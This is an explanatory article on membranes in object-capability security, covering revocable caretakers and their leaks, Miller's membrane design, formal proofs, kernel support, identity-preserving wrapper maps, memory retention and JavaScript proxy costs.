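# Membranes: revoking and restricting every reference that crosses a boundary

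## References, authority and the limits of a single revocable wrapper

In computer security, a membrane is a layer of wrapper objects around a group of objects in a running program. Code outside the group holds wrappers in place of the objects inside, and code inside holds wrappers in place of the objects outside. One switch and one policy control all the wrappers, so whoever controls the switch can cut off all access through the layer in a single step. Firefox is probably the best-known program that uses membranes. Mozilla relies on them to control contact between objects that belong to different websites, according to *What is a membrane?*, a post on Edward Z. Yang's blog.

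Membranes exist because a simpler device, a single forwarding object that its owner can switch off, leaks in a way that is easy to miss. Explaining the leak requires some terms from capability security, an approach to access control that treats a program's references to objects as its access rights.

### Objects, references and capabilities

An object combines code with state, and the state consists largely of references to other objects. Objects interact by sending messages along those references, which in most languages means calling methods. An object graph is a set of objects and the references between them. The graph changes as the program runs, because a message can carry references as arguments and the receiver can store them.

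*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis built around a secure programming language called E, uses this graph as the access-control system itself. A reference picks out an object and gives its holder both the right and the means to use it. Miller reserves the word "capability" for references to anything other than data. Data, such as the number 7, needs separate treatment because anyone who can work out the number already has it, so guarding the reference is pointless.

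The idea works only if programs cannot forge references or reach objects from outside the reference graph. Many ordinary languages narrowly fail this requirement. C++ lets programmers turn an integer into a pointer. Java has static variables that any object can change, so two objects can use one to pass things to each other even if neither holds a reference to the other.

Operating systems mostly work on a different principle. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* shows the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two strings to `cp`. To turn these into files, `cp` has to run with the power to open any file the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files itself and hands them to `cat`. Unix still runs `cat` with all of the user's power, but `cat` needs only the two open files. *Capability Myths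 Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, calls the kind of power that `cp` depends on ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it.

### How access spreads

Miller gives objects human names, so Alice, Bob and Carol below are three objects, possibly the work of three programmers who have no reason to rely on one another. Suppose Bob holds a reference to Carol. Miller allows only four explanations:

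- Bob already had the reference when the analysis began (initial conditions).
- Bob created Carol, and at that moment held the only reference to Carol (parenthood).
- Alice, already holding a reference to Carol, created Bob with that reference built in (endowment).
- Alice, already holding references to both, sent Bob a message such as `bob.foo(carol)` (introduction).

Assignment doesn't appear on the list because it only lets Bob drop or rearrange references that Bob already has.

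Returning a reference is also an introduction, with the callee in Alice's role, because Miller models an ordinary method call as two messages. The caller creates a small object to receive the answer and passes it along with the call, and the callee then sends the answer to that object. The leak described below depends on introduction through a return value.

Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path joins two parts of the graph, nothing inside either part can create one. If a few objects bridge the two parts, everything that passes between them, including any new reference, depends on what those objects do. Miller and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the charge that capability systems cannot limit the spread of access, since Alice cannot delegate to Bob if she has no path to him.

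### Permission and authority

Bridging objects make it necessary to distinguish permission from authority, which are both commonly called "access". Permission is the direct right to use an object, which in an object graph means holding a reference to it. Authority is every effect one can cause, including effects through other objects. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to the Unix password file, but Alice does, and she writes there any text that Bob sends. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. One cannot tell this from the permissions alone, because it also depends on Alice's behaviour.

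Miller sorts the ways to check whether a system is safe by difficulty and reliability. Checking who holds which reference now is trivial but unsafe, because it misses every indirect route. Working out exactly what authority Bob will eventually have is intractable, because it depends on what arbitrary programs will do. Assuming that every object will do the worst it can gives a safe answer from the shape of the graph alone, but rules out many arrangements that are fine. The useful middle course is to study the behaviour of a few small objects and assume the worst of all the others. Miller's case for capability systems depends on this being feasible, and he thinks it is, because the few objects that enforce a policy tend to be short programs.

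### The caretaker

The smallest such program is the caretaker, which Miller takes, slightly simplified, from David Redell's 1974 thesis. Alice has access to Carol and wants to give Bob temporary access. Sending `bob.foo(carol)` would give Bob full and permanent access, so Alice instead creates a forwarder, `carol2`, and a gate. She gives `carol2` to Bob and keeps the gate. While the gate is open, `carol2` passes every message on to Carol and returns the answer. Once Alice closes the gate, `carol2` only throws errors.

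If Bob passes `carol2` to a fourth object, Ted, closing the gate cuts off Ted as well, as Miller and colleagues point out, and Alice need not know that Ted exists. The wrapper also counters the long-standing objection, which Chander, Dean and Mitchell still made in 2001, that revocation is infeasible in systems of unforgeable references. Miller and Shapiro reply that Chander, Dean and Mitchell had analysed only permissions. Bob never had permission to use Carol, only `carol2`, and keeps that permission after the gate closes. Bob's permissions are therefore unchanged, but Bob no longer has authority over Carol.

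The same limitation can mislead an administrator. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of every subject with access to a compromised object. Bob would be missing from that list because Alice took the precaution of lending him access to Carol through a caretaker.

### How the caretaker leaks

The caretaker forwards messages and answers without looking at them, and an answer can be a reference. JavaScript's built-in `Map`, a table of keys and values, gives a harmless-looking case. Its `set` method stores a value and returns the map itself, so that programmers can chain several calls on one line. Let Carol be a `Map`, and let `makeCaretaker` build the pair just described:

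```js
const carol = new Map();
const [carol2, gate] = makeCaretaker(carol);
bob.use(carol2);

// in Bob's code, while the gate is open
const kept = carol2.set("note", "hello");

// in Alice's code, later
gate.disable();

// in Bob's code, after that
carol2.get("note");   // throws an error
kept.get("note");     // returns "hello"
```

The forwarder relayed `set` to Carol, Carol returned a reference to itself, and the forwarder passed that reference to Bob. By the rules above, this is an introduction. Bob now has a direct reference to Carol and can pass it to Ted, and Alice's gate has no effect on Bob's or Ted's use of it.

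This can happen even if Carol never returns itself. Suppose Carol is a directory whose `open` method returns file objects. Closing the gate stops Bob from using the directory through the wrapper, but Bob can still use every file already opened. If any of those files has a method that returns its parent directory, Bob can use it to reach Carol again. None of this requires malice, since most interfaces are meant to return useful objects.

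References also leak in the other direction. Suppose Bob calls `carol2.subscribe(listener)`, passing one of his own objects for Carol to notify of changes. The forwarder relays the argument unchanged, so Carol now holds a direct reference to an object on Bob's side. She can keep calling it after the gate closes, and can pass it a reference to herself in a notification. A caretaker that inspected only return values would miss this leak.

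Miller and Shapiro acknowledged in a footnote that the simple caretaker depends on Alice assuming that Carol will not give clients direct access to Carol. If Carol's methods accept and return only data, the assumption holds and Alice needs only a caretaker. Otherwise Alice's programmer has to study the code of the caretaker, of Carol, and of every object that Carol might hand out, which gives up most of the advantage of relying on one short program. The programmer could instead write a special caretaker for Carol's interface that wraps each file that `open` returns, but every kind of object would need its own caretaker, and a method later added to Carol could again give clients direct access.

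A membrane applies the same repair to every capability that crosses the boundary in either direction, putting a caretaker around each one and tying all the caretakers to one switch. Miller offers it for the case where Alice can rely on neither Bob nor Carol, who may "both strive to remain connected".

### Where the idea and the name came from

Redell's thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), is about the "computer utility", a large shared machine on which strangers would rent programs and data to one another. Redell wanted the holder of an access right to be able to pass it on freely, even to sublet it, but he also wanted the owner to be able to take it back, for instance from a renter who had stopped paying. Much of the thesis is about the conflict between these two goals. One of the facilities he designed was revocable parameters for calls between subsystems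 that distrust each other.

KeyKOS, a capability operating system that ran commercial applications on IBM mainframes from 1983, extended a restriction on one reference to all the references behind it. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes trees of nodes, where each node holds capabilities (KeyKOS calls them keys) to pages of data or to further nodes. The designers wanted a key that gave read-only access to a whole tree. A key that only allowed fetching was too strong, because its holder could fetch a full-strength key to a lower node and use it to make changes. So they added the sense key, which weakens every key fetched through it. The problem is very similar to the caretaker's, and so is the solution, which is to apply the restriction to each reference as it comes out. A sense key works in only one direction and cannot be switched off, so it is at best a partial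 ancestor of the membrane.

Miller later traced membranes to KeySAFE, a design for enforcing military clearance levels on KeyKOS, which Susan Rajunas described in a technical report of March 1989. He did this in the comments under ezyang's post, quoting a line from his own thesis that calls its techniques an idealization of KeySAFE's. That line closes the chapter on confinement, which uses a membrane in one example but comes two chapters after the one that introduces membranes. The 1989 date is therefore Miller's own interpretation, and he added that he did not know how much earlier the actual invention was.

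Card (2016), in *capability revocation etc*, a message to the mailing list of the Tahoe-LAFS storage project, reported that the earliest mention of the name "membrane" he could find was by Miller in January 2003 on e-lang, the list for the E language. Miller had apparently not yet replaced the caretaker with the membrane in his own writing. In an example in *Paradigm Regained*, from the same year, one object lends another a communication channel through a caretaker. Miller's thesis, three years later, uses a membrane in the same example.

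The earliest paper Card gives is a 2005 report, Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy's *Capability confinement by membranes*, but most of it is about a different construct with the same name. Their membrane is an execution context in the language Oz that carries a set of unforgeable values, and code running in it can use only those values. They borrowed the name from the Kell calculus, a formal model of concurrent processes. Near the end they describe the e-lang idea as an alternative, with revocation in general as its original purpose, and remark that no detailed design or implementation was available yet. They also grant it an advantage over their own construct, which separates naming an object from having the right to use it. That separation lets an attacker trick a program into using its rights on the attacker's behalf, which is called the confused deputy problem. A wrapper avoids it because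 it is a different reference from the original and carries its own, possibly revoked, access.

Miller's thesis followed with working code in a single figure, and he credits the example to Marc Stiegler, the main developer of applications in E. In the comments under ezyang's post, Miller claimed to have coined the term and to have been the first to use the concept in a programming language, though he said he had not invented it. Another commenter, Sam Tobin-Hochstadt, had pointed out that membranes are closely related to higher-order contracts, which are run-time checks that follow functions as they pass in and out of a checked component. Miller agreed and said that the two lines of work had developed at around the same time, before either group discovered the other. He thought he should perhaps retract his claim to the first use in a language.

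## How a membrane wraps every crossing and revokes all of them

Miller sets out the membrane in a single figure of his thesis, in fewer than thirty lines of E. In pseudocode it looks like this:

```
function makeMembrane(target):
    enabled = true

    function wrap(x):
        if isData(x): return x
        return a new wrapper that, on receiving (method, args):
            if not enabled: throw "disabled"
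            wrappedArgs = wrap(a) for each a in args
            result = send (method, wrappedArgs) to x
            return wrap(result)

    gate.enable()  sets enabled = true
    gate.disable() sets enabled = false
    return wrap(target) and gate
```

The function `wrap` implements nearly all of the membrane. It returns data unchanged, because revocation cannot take back a number Bob has already received. For anything else, it creates a caretaker that also calls `wrap` on each argument before passing the message on, and on the answer before returning it.

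The variable `enabled` is the shared switch. `makeMembrane` creates it once, and every wrapper that results from that call reads it. Closing the gate therefore takes a single assignment, and Alice does not need a list of the wrappers. Miller's gate can also reopen, and every wrapper that anyone kept then works again. To make the revocation permanent, Alice has to discard the gate after closing it, or build a membrane whose gate has no `enable`.

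### A folder, a file and a callback

Suppose Alice lends Bob a folder. The folder can open files, and it accepts listeners, which are objects it notifies whenever someone adds a file.

```js
const [folder2, gate] = makeMembrane(folder);
bob.use(folder2);

// in Bob's code
const file2 = folder2.open("notes.txt");
folder2.subscribe(listener);

// later, in the folder's code, for each listener it has stored
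storedListener.added(report);
```

Bob first calls `open`. The switch is on and the file name is data, so the wrapper passes the call to the real folder unchanged. The folder returns the real file, the wrapper puts it through `wrap`, and Bob receives `file2`. A plain caretaker would have given him the file itself. If files have a method that returns their parent folder, Bob can call it on `file2`, but he gets only another wrapper around the folder.

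Bob then calls `subscribe` and passes his own listener object. The listener is not data, so the membrane wraps it in `listener2`, which the folder stores.

Later, code on the folder's side adds a report, and the folder calls `added` on its stored listener, `listener2`. The folder is now the caller and Bob's object is the target, but the same code runs. `listener2` checks the switch, wraps the report, and calls Bob's real listener with `report2`.

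After these three calls the references stand as follows.

| Holder | Reference | Once Alice closes the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | `folder2`, `file2`, `report2` | every call throws an error |
| Folder | `listener2` | every call throws an error |
| Bob | his own `listener` | still works |
| Folder | the real file and report | still works |
| Alice | the real `folder` | still works |

If Bob passes `file2` back to the folder, for instance to ask the folder to delete it, Miller's code wraps the wrapper, and the folder cannot recognise the result as one of its own files. Practical membranes unwrap the reference instead, using bookkeeping that the next section describes. Miller says his simplified version has the required security properties but is not yet practically efficient.

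### Why no bare reference gets across

The trace covers one folder and one Bob, but the claimed invariant is general. Except for data, an object on either side never holds a direct reference to an object on the other side, only a wrapper.

The argument is an induction over messages. At the start, Bob has `folder2` and the two sides have no other connection, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds up to some moment. An object can then gain a new reference only through creation or a message. A new object belongs to its creator's side, and the creator can endow it only with references the creator already has, so creation adds no connection across the boundary. A message between two objects on the same side can carry only references that side already has. A message between the two sides has to go through a wrapper, since by assumption the sender holds nothing else that leads across. The wrapper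 replaces every non-data argument with a wrapper and does the same to the answer, so the invariant still holds.

Every route across the boundary goes through a wrapper that checks the switch before forwarding anything, so no new message gets across once the switch is off. This depends on the few lines of code in `wrap`, not on what Bob's or the folder's code does, so Alice can use a membrane even when she can rely on neither.

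It does depend on some other things:

- Alice herself must not break the separation. She holds direct references to both the folder and Bob, and one careless `bob.use(folder)` would defeat the membrane.
- The two sides must have no shared place to leave references for each other, such as a global variable. Real languages often fail this condition, and a later section deals with it.
- The data test has to be strict. An array of files may look like a plain value, but if `isData` let it through, Bob could take the bare files out of it. The membrane has to wrap the array as an object, and then each file gets its own wrapper as Bob takes it out.
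- Errors count as answers. Miller's figure has no line for them, but a JavaScript method can throw any value, including a reference to its own object. A JavaScript membrane therefore has to catch whatever the target throws and wrap it before throwing it on.

### What closing the gate leaves alone

A wrapper checks the switch once, before it forwards a message, so a call that has passed the check runs to the end. If the membrane is revoked when the folder has deleted fifty of a hundred files, the folder still deletes the other fifty. Bob also gets the result, because Miller's code doesn't check the switch again before returning it. A string arrives intact, but a file arrives in a wrapper that no longer works.

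Access that Bob has from elsewhere survives too. If Dave gave Bob a direct reference to the folder last week, the invariant was false from the start, and Alice's gate does not affect that reference. The same is true of a wrapper from another membrane around the same folder, which has its own switch. Bob also keeps any data he has already read.

However, closing the gate also cuts off everything that Bob lent the folder, which Alice may not have considered. Losing a listener is probably harmless, but if Bob lent the folder temporary storage through the membrane, the folder can no longer read what it put there or tell Bob that it has finished with the storage. Code on both sides has to allow for any call on a borrowed object failing at any moment.

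### Unplanned composition

Several parties may each want to restrict the same access without having agreed on anything. Miller's example begins with Cassie, who wants a one-way channel from Q, an object with secret clearance, to Bond, which has top secret clearance. She writes two functions that share a variable. She gives Q `writeDiode`, which stores an integer in the variable, and gives Bond `readDiode`, which returns it. The variable accepts only integers, so Q cannot use it to send Bond a reference that would let Bond pass information back down to Q.

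Q now builds a gizmo that may have bugs and needs to use the channel. He puts a membrane around `writeDiode`, gives the gizmo the wrapper and keeps the gate. Cassie does not know about the membrane, and she sees Q, the gizmo and the membrane as just Q. Q does not need to know how `writeDiode` works. Both policies still hold. The gizmo can send integers up only until Q closes the gate, and it can never send a reference.

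The membrane's data test lets an integer through unwrapped, so Cassie's variable accepts it. If the membrane wrapped everything, the variable would receive a wrapper instead of an integer, and the channel would stop working.

The reasoning in Miller's example, which has one membrane and one diode, also applies to two membranes. Suppose Cassie had lent `writeDiode` to Q through a membrane of her own. Q's wrapper would forward the gizmo's calls to Cassie's wrapper, so they would reach the diode only while both gates were open. Cassie could cut off both Q and the gizmo, and Q could cut off the gizmo alone, without either consulting the other. If a call returned an object, Cassie's membrane would wrap it first and Q's membrane would wrap it again, so the gizmo would lose access to it as soon as either gate closed.

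This kind of nesting can leave someone unable to use a gate, because a gate is itself an object that they hold a reference to. Jaradin and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in the Oz construct that they also called a membrane, where an attacker could try to defeat revocation by confining the revoker. With wrappers, if Alice receives her gate through Dave's membrane and Dave then closes his own gate, her reference to her gate can stop working while the membrane it controls stays open, so she is safer holding the gate directly.

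### What researchers have proved

The induction above is informal and does not cover concurrency. In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray checked small models of the membrane with a tool that searches every sequence of events a model allows. He wrote the models in CSP, a notation for processes that interact through shared events. Each model has a client, a membrane and two objects behind the membrane. The client and the two protected objects may send any reference they hold to anything they can reach. Murray modelled both a programming language in which only one object runs at a time and an operating system in which every object is a process and all of them run at once.

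The tool found no sequence in either setting in which the client called a protected object directly. Murray then added a switch and a revoker, and tested whether the membrane could still call anyone after the revoker had returned. In the single-threaded setting it could not. In the concurrent setting it could, and the tool produced the sequence:

1. The client calls the membrane.
2. The membrane reads the switch, which is on.
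3. The client calls the revoker, which turns the switch off and returns.
4. The membrane forwards the client's original call to the protected object.

This variant of the earlier running call is more awkward for Alice, because the protected object had not yet received the call when `gate.disable()` returned. In a concurrent system, she therefore cannot treat that return as proof that access has ended.

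Murray acknowledges the models' limits. The tool needs a finite number of states, so he does not model object creation, and he uses one process to represent all of the membrane's wrappers. That process cannot receive a call while it is waiting for the answer to another. I would add that the model therefore can't represent a folder that notifies a new listener from within `subscribe`, because the notification comes back through the membrane during the original call. Murray does name recursive calls as a weakness, and he points to a real vulnerability of that kind in a different capability pattern.

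Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) proved something more general in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* and checked the proof with the Coq proof assistant. Their small language has functions, pairs, threads and mutable memory locations, and the goal is to protect a memory location. The central definition is that a value is low-integrity, or low, if no code can extract a direct reference to private state from it. Numbers are always low. A pair is low if both of its parts are. A function is low if any result it returns for a low argument is also low.

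Their membrane takes two translations, one for locations going out to untrusted code and one for locations coming in. It leaves numbers alone and translates pairs part by part. It replaces a function `f` with a new function that translates its argument inward, calls `f`, and translates the result outward, as Miller's wrapper does. The theorem holds for any two conditions on locations, Ψ₁ for the inside and Ψ₂ for the outside. If the outward translation turns every location satisfying Ψ₁ into a value satisfying Ψ₂, and the inward translation does the reverse, then the membrane does the same for every value built from such locations, however deeply nested.

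A second theorem, called robust safety, explains why this is useful. If verified code gives out only low values, none of its assertions will fail, whatever untrusted code it runs with, as long as the untrusted code starts out with no memory locations and contains no assertions of its own.

These theorems cover less than Miller's program does, in three ways that matter for Alice. They protect the integrity of private state but not its secrecy, since a private number counts as low and may leave. Swasey and colleagues' concrete membrane requires one side to be verified code that allocates its shareable locations through the membrane's own function, whereas Miller's Alice can rely on neither side. Their membrane also has no switch for revoking access.

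They verify revocation separately, for a caretaker. It uses one lock for all the functions it wraps, and `disable` takes the same lock, so `disable` returns only after any running call has finished. That closes the gap Murray found, but it also means that only one call at a time can go through the caretaker, and a call that never finishes blocks revocation forever. If the protected function calls back into Bob's code, Bob can delay his own revocation for as long as he likes. Alice has to choose between revocation that takes effect at once but lets a last call through, and revocation that waits for running calls to finish but that Bob may be able to delay.

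Swasey and colleagues also discuss Murray's doctoral thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), which took the CSP approach further. They consider its results useful, but object that one cannot use them directly to verify a program that relies on the patterns. Their own specifications are meant for that purpose. Neither approach covers a revocable membrane between two untrusted sides that call each other back.

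### Can a membrane confuse a deputy?

Jaradin and colleagues recommend their Oz construct only as a backup to careful distribution of references, because of the risk of confused deputies. In their example of the attack, a server writes its output to whatever file the client names, and a client tricks it into overwriting the server's own files.

They accept that Miller's membrane avoids the problem. If Alice has closed the gate and Bob passes `file2` to a backup program with its own direct access to the same file, the program gets an error when it calls `file2`.

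The problem can return, though, in a membrane that unwraps returning references. Suppose Alice's membrane gives Bob read-only access, and the backup program is on the inside. Bob asks the program to copy `report2` over `file2`. The membrane hands the program the real `file2`, and the program overwrites a file that Bob was only allowed to read. With Miller's code, the program would receive a wrapper around Bob's read-only wrapper, and the write would fail. Unwrapping does no such harm in a membrane that only revokes, because Bob could have made the same change himself before his access was revoked. If the membrane also restricts access, either its policy has to check the arguments of a call or the backup program has to check what Bob may do.

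### Why a kernel cannot supply general membranes

If an operating system's kernel provided membranes, programs would not need to build their own wrappers. In the mailing-list post *Forward*, Brinkmann (2007) compared membranes with the ways kernels let one process give another access. Mach and EROS copy the capability, while L4, a family of very small kernels, maps it, which lets the giver take the access back later. Brinkmann thought it was easy to show that one version of L4 already had the semantics of membranes. But he saw a difficulty with a capability that already belongs to one membrane and is fetched through another, because its lifetime depends on both.

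Shapiro (2007), in *Re*, a reply on the same day, argued that the difficulty was worse than that. Shapiro had supervised Miller's thesis and was working on a capability kernel himself. He considered a call of the form

```
cresult = c0->method(data args, c0, c1, ..., cn)
```

and held that the lifetime of `cresult` depends on the lifetimes of all the capabilities from `c0` to `cn`, with no way of knowing in advance which will die first. Membranes also have to intercept every call, and not only those that delegate access. To support them, the L4 kernel would have to track full causal dependencies across all communication between processes. Shapiro concluded that general membranes are possible only in user-level code, and that once a program has one, the partial version that L4's mapping provides is at best no help and may make selective revocation harder.

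Brinkmann asked why anything but `c0` should limit the result, since few operations take capabilities as arguments and even fewer return them. Shapiro answered that participants on cap-talk, a mailing list about capabilities, had defined the membrane under discussion that way.

Miller's code does not follow either rule exactly. It wraps the result in the membrane of `c0`, the reference that received the call. If the method used `c1` to obtain the result, and `c1` came through another membrane, the result already has that membrane's wrapper too. If the method never used `c1`, the result does not depend on it. There is no need to predict which switch will close first, because a later call passes through every wrapper on its route and any closed one stops it. A kernel, by contrast, can observe several capabilities entering a process and one coming out, but it cannot determine which of them the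 result came from without following the computation in between.

Shapiro's argument is therefore a reason to build membranes in languages and libraries, where the nesting of the wrappers records these dependencies. Kernels can still help with the simpler case of a caretaker. Shapiro's own kernel, Coyotos, provides one as a forwarding object that a program can put in front of a capability and later destroy.

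## Object identity, double wrapping and memory

Miller's `wrap` also wraps its own wrappers, as when Bob passes `file2` back to the folder. An object that crosses the boundary k times therefore ends up inside k wrappers, and every later call to it checks the switch k times.

The growth can be much faster than that, because each layer also wraps the arguments and results that pass through it. Suppose the folder's side lends Bob a function that returns its argument, and Bob applies the function to itself. If his reference has k layers, the argument gains k more on the way in and another k on the way out, so the function comes back with 3k layers. If he starts with one layer and does this five times, using the new reference each time, he ends up with 243.

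New wrappers also break programs that compare references. In JavaScript, `a === b` tests whether two references lead to the same object. Van Cutsem and Miller (2010), in *Proxies*, the paper that introduced JavaScript's interface for building wrappers, point out that an object passed through a membrane twice arrives as two wrappers that are not equal. This matters when Bob wants the folder to stop notifying him:

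```js
folder2.subscribe(listener);     // the folder stores listener2
folder2.unsubscribe(listener);   // the folder receives listener3
```

The folder searches its list for `listener3`, doesn't find it and removes nothing. Bob sees no error and keeps getting notifications. Retrying won't help, since each attempt creates another wrapper.

### Two maps

Van Cutsem and Miller's repair is to have the membrane maintain two maps, one from each original to its wrapper and one from each wrapper back to its original. In pseudocode, a function `cross` replaces `wrap`:

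```
wrapperOf  = new map     // original -> wrapper
originalOf = new map     // wrapper -> original

function cross(x):
    if isData(x): return x
    if originalOf has x: return originalOf[x]
    if wrapperOf has x: return wrapperOf[x]
    w = new wrapper for x, using cross on arguments and results
    wrapperOf[x] = w
    originalOf[w] = x
    return w
```

When Bob subscribes, neither map contains `listener`, so the membrane creates `listener2` and records it in both. When he unsubscribes, the membrane looks up `listener` in `wrapperOf` and gets `listener2` again, so the folder finds it in its list. If the folder hands `listener2` back to Bob, the membrane uses `originalOf` to give him `listener` instead.

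Unwrapping does not let a bare reference across, because a wrapper is used only on the opposite side from its original, so a wrapper that crosses is returning to its original's side. This holds only if every membrane has its own maps. Suppose Alice puts Bob and Ted behind two membranes that share one pair of maps. Bob gives `file2` to Alice, and she sends it to Ted. Ted's membrane finds `file2` in `originalOf` and gives Ted the real file. With separate maps, Ted's membrane has no record of `file2` and wraps it like any other object.

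A short loop shows how much the maps save. The folder's `touch` method calls one method on the file, passing a number to set its date, and then returns the file.

```js
let f = folder2.open("notes.txt");
for (let i = 0; i < 100; i++) {
    f = folder2.touch(f);
}
```

Without maps, `open` creates one wrapper and each round adds two, so after 100 rounds Bob ends up with the file wrapped in 201 layers. In round i, the folder's own call to the file passes through 2i wrappers, for a total of 10,100 wrapper calls over the whole loop. With maps, `touch` receives the real file and calls it directly, and Bob gets the same wrapper back every time.

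| After the loop | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrappers created around the file | 201 | 1 |
| Wrappers that Bob's next call passes through | 201 | 1 |
| Wrappers passed by the folder's own 100 calls | 10,100 | 0 |
| `f === folder2.open("notes.txt")` | false | true |

### Which comparisons survive

A membrane with these maps preserves three equalities:

- The same object always gives the same wrapper.
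- A round trip gives back the original. If Bob borrows a function `id` that returns its argument, `id(v) === v` for any object `v` of his.
- Relations between properties hold on both sides. If `file.parent === folder` on the inside, then `file2.parent === folder2` on the outside.

The third follows from the first because both expressions lead to the same original, which has one entry in `wrapperOf`. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (2016) calls a membrane identity-preserving if no target has more than one proxy, the JavaScript term for such a wrapper. Without that property, reading `file2.parent` twice gives two different proxies, so `file2.parent === file2.parent` is false.

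Unwrapping also lets methods find private data stored outside an object. Some JavaScript classes keep an object's private fields in a separate table, with the object itself as the key. If a single proxy wraps the object, a method called through the proxy runs with the proxy as `this`, and the table has no entry for it. Asked about this on JavaScript's design mailing list, in *Aren’t membranes incompatible with private data via WeakMaps?*, Miller answered that membranes avoid the problem because the class, its instances and its tables are all on one side. When the call crosses the boundary, the membrane unwraps the proxy, so the method looks up the real object.

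### What the maps keep in memory

An ordinary JavaScript `Map` keeps its keys and values alive. Every wrapper needs the two maps, so if Bob keeps even one wrapper, the garbage collector cannot free any object that has ever crossed the membrane. Van Cutsem and Miller thought nobody could write the maps in the JavaScript of 2010 without leaking memory. They pointed to weak maps as a solution, which were then a proposal and are now part of the language.

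An entry in a weak map does not keep its key alive, and it keeps its value alive only while something else can reach the key. The second property matters for `wrapperOf` because its values refer back to their keys. The entry for `file` contains `file2`, which needs a reference to `file` to forward calls. In a table with weak keys and ordinary values, the entry would keep `file2` alive, `file2` would keep `file` alive, and the entry would never be removed. With a weak map, the collector can free the file and its wrapper together.

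Even so, the real file and its wrapper, `file2`, keep each other in memory. While Bob holds `file2`, the real file stays in memory with everything it refers to, which may include the whole folder. Firefox's developers had to deal with wrappers that kept closed pages in memory this way. `file2` also stays in memory for as long as the file does, even if Bob dropped it long ago. The membrane therefore keeps one wrapper for each object that has crossed it, for as long as that object stays in memory.

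*Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript* (Keil, Guria and colleagues, 2015) describes an incident with run-time contracts in Racket that suggests discarding wrappers nobody holds can cause harm. Racket's preferences framework wrapped each callback in a contract and stored the wrapper in a weak table. Nothing else referred to the wrapper, so the next garbage collection removed it and the callback silently disappeared. A cache like `wrapperOf` would have kept the wrapper for as long as the program kept the original callback.

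Closing Miller's gate frees no memory, because a revoked wrapper still refers to its target. If the wrappers instead look up their targets in `originalOf`, the membrane can discard both maps when Alice closes the gate, which releases all the targets at once. Every call then needs an extra lookup.

### What the wrappers and maps cost

Published timings measure the overhead of wrappers more than that of maps. Van Cutsem and Miller measured a prototype of JavaScript proxies in Mozilla's engine in 2010, on a 2.66 GHz Mac Pro. Reading a property took 0.39 microseconds on an ordinary object and 0.73 through one forwarding proxy, or 1.87 times as long. Through the proxy, a function call took 1.29 times as long, and listing an object's properties took 2.53 times as long. If every further layer added the same 0.34 microseconds, one read through the 201 layers of the earlier loop would take about 69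 microseconds.

The prototype was unoptimized, and engines have improved since. The team behind V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, later reported making one kind of proxy operation 27% to 438% faster when the programmer supplies a function to intercept it, but up to 23% slower when the programmer does not. Membranes intercept nearly everything, so they should mostly benefit from the speedup.

None of these figures includes a wrapper cache. Keil and colleagues describe a choice between spending time maintaining a weak map and wasting space on duplicate wrappers, but they measured neither. My guess is that the lookups are worthwhile for any object that crosses the boundary often, as in the loop above, and slightly wasteful for objects that cross once.

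### More than two parties

Two maps are enough for two sides, because an object is either an original or a wrapper. With three sides, the membrane also has to record which side each reference belongs to. Using a separate membrane for each pair of parties requires six membranes for four parties and breaks object identity again. If Ted gets a file directly from Alice and also through Bob, he holds two unequal wrappers for it.

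es7-membrane's *The concepts driving a membrane*, the documentation of a JavaScript library, solves this with one shared record per object. Each side has a name, and the record has a field for each name:

```js
const record = { wet: file, dry: fileForBob, damp: fileForTed };
map.set(file, record);
map.set(fileForBob, record);
map.set(fileForTed, record);
```

The weak map associates the original and each of its proxies with the same record. When a reference crosses, the membrane looks up the record and returns the field for the receiving side. A later edition of *The concepts driving a membrane*, written after the library became es-membrane, explains that the record makes more than two sides possible, and uses "wet", "dry", "damp" and "steamy" as sample names for them.

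With a shared record, if Bob passes his proxy to Ted, Ted gets a proxy for the original file, not a proxy around Bob's. Calls are faster, but Ted's access no longer runs through Bob's. With nested membranes, closing Bob's gate would also cut off Ted, and Ted could never do more than Bob. A shared record does not automatically enforce either limit. The library lets programmers filter an object's properties for one proxy or for all of its proxies, and a filter on Bob's proxy alone would not restrict Ted. Whoever sets up the membrane has to decide what each side may do, regardless of where it got the reference.

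Nested proxies can sometimes be merged into one without losing their restrictions. In *Efficient Dynamic Access Analysis Using JavaScript Proxies*, Keil and Thiemann (2013) attach to each proxy a rule stating which chains of properties its holder may read or write. To wrap a proxy, they create a new one that points directly at the underlying object and enforces both rules. At first, redundant rules and access records piled up, and they could not analyse test cases with many objects in a reasonable time until they compressed the records and simplified the rules. The method also requires rules that a program can combine, so two arbitrary pieces of checking code would still have to run one after the other.

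### Should a wrapper equal its target?

The maps solve the identity problem for a membrane because the original and its wrapper never meet on the same side. Contracts are different. A programmer who adds a contract to one reference usually leaves other references to the same object bare. Keil and Thiemann (2013), in *On the Proxy Identity Crisis*, raised this problem, and Keil and colleagues illustrated it two years later with a function that pays a bonus into two accounts:

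```js
function addBonus(acc1, acc2, amount) {
    acc1.balance += amount;
    if (acc1 !== acc2) acc2.balance += amount;
}
```

`addBonus` compares its two account arguments to avoid paying the same account twice. If `restricted` is a proxy for `account` with a contract that forbids a negative balance, `addBonus(restricted, account, 40)` adds 80 instead of 40, because the proxy and the account are not equal. The balance never became negative, so the contract changed the behaviour of a program that obeyed it.

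JavaScript's proxies are opaque, so each has its own identity. Keil and colleagues proposed adding transparent proxies, which compare equal to their targets, and built two versions in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine. In one, the proxy's handler decides whether it is transparent. The other has a separate constructor for transparent proxies. Library code sometimes has to tell a proxy from its target, as a membrane does when it unwraps, so the constructor accepts a secret token, and code that has the token can tell them apart.

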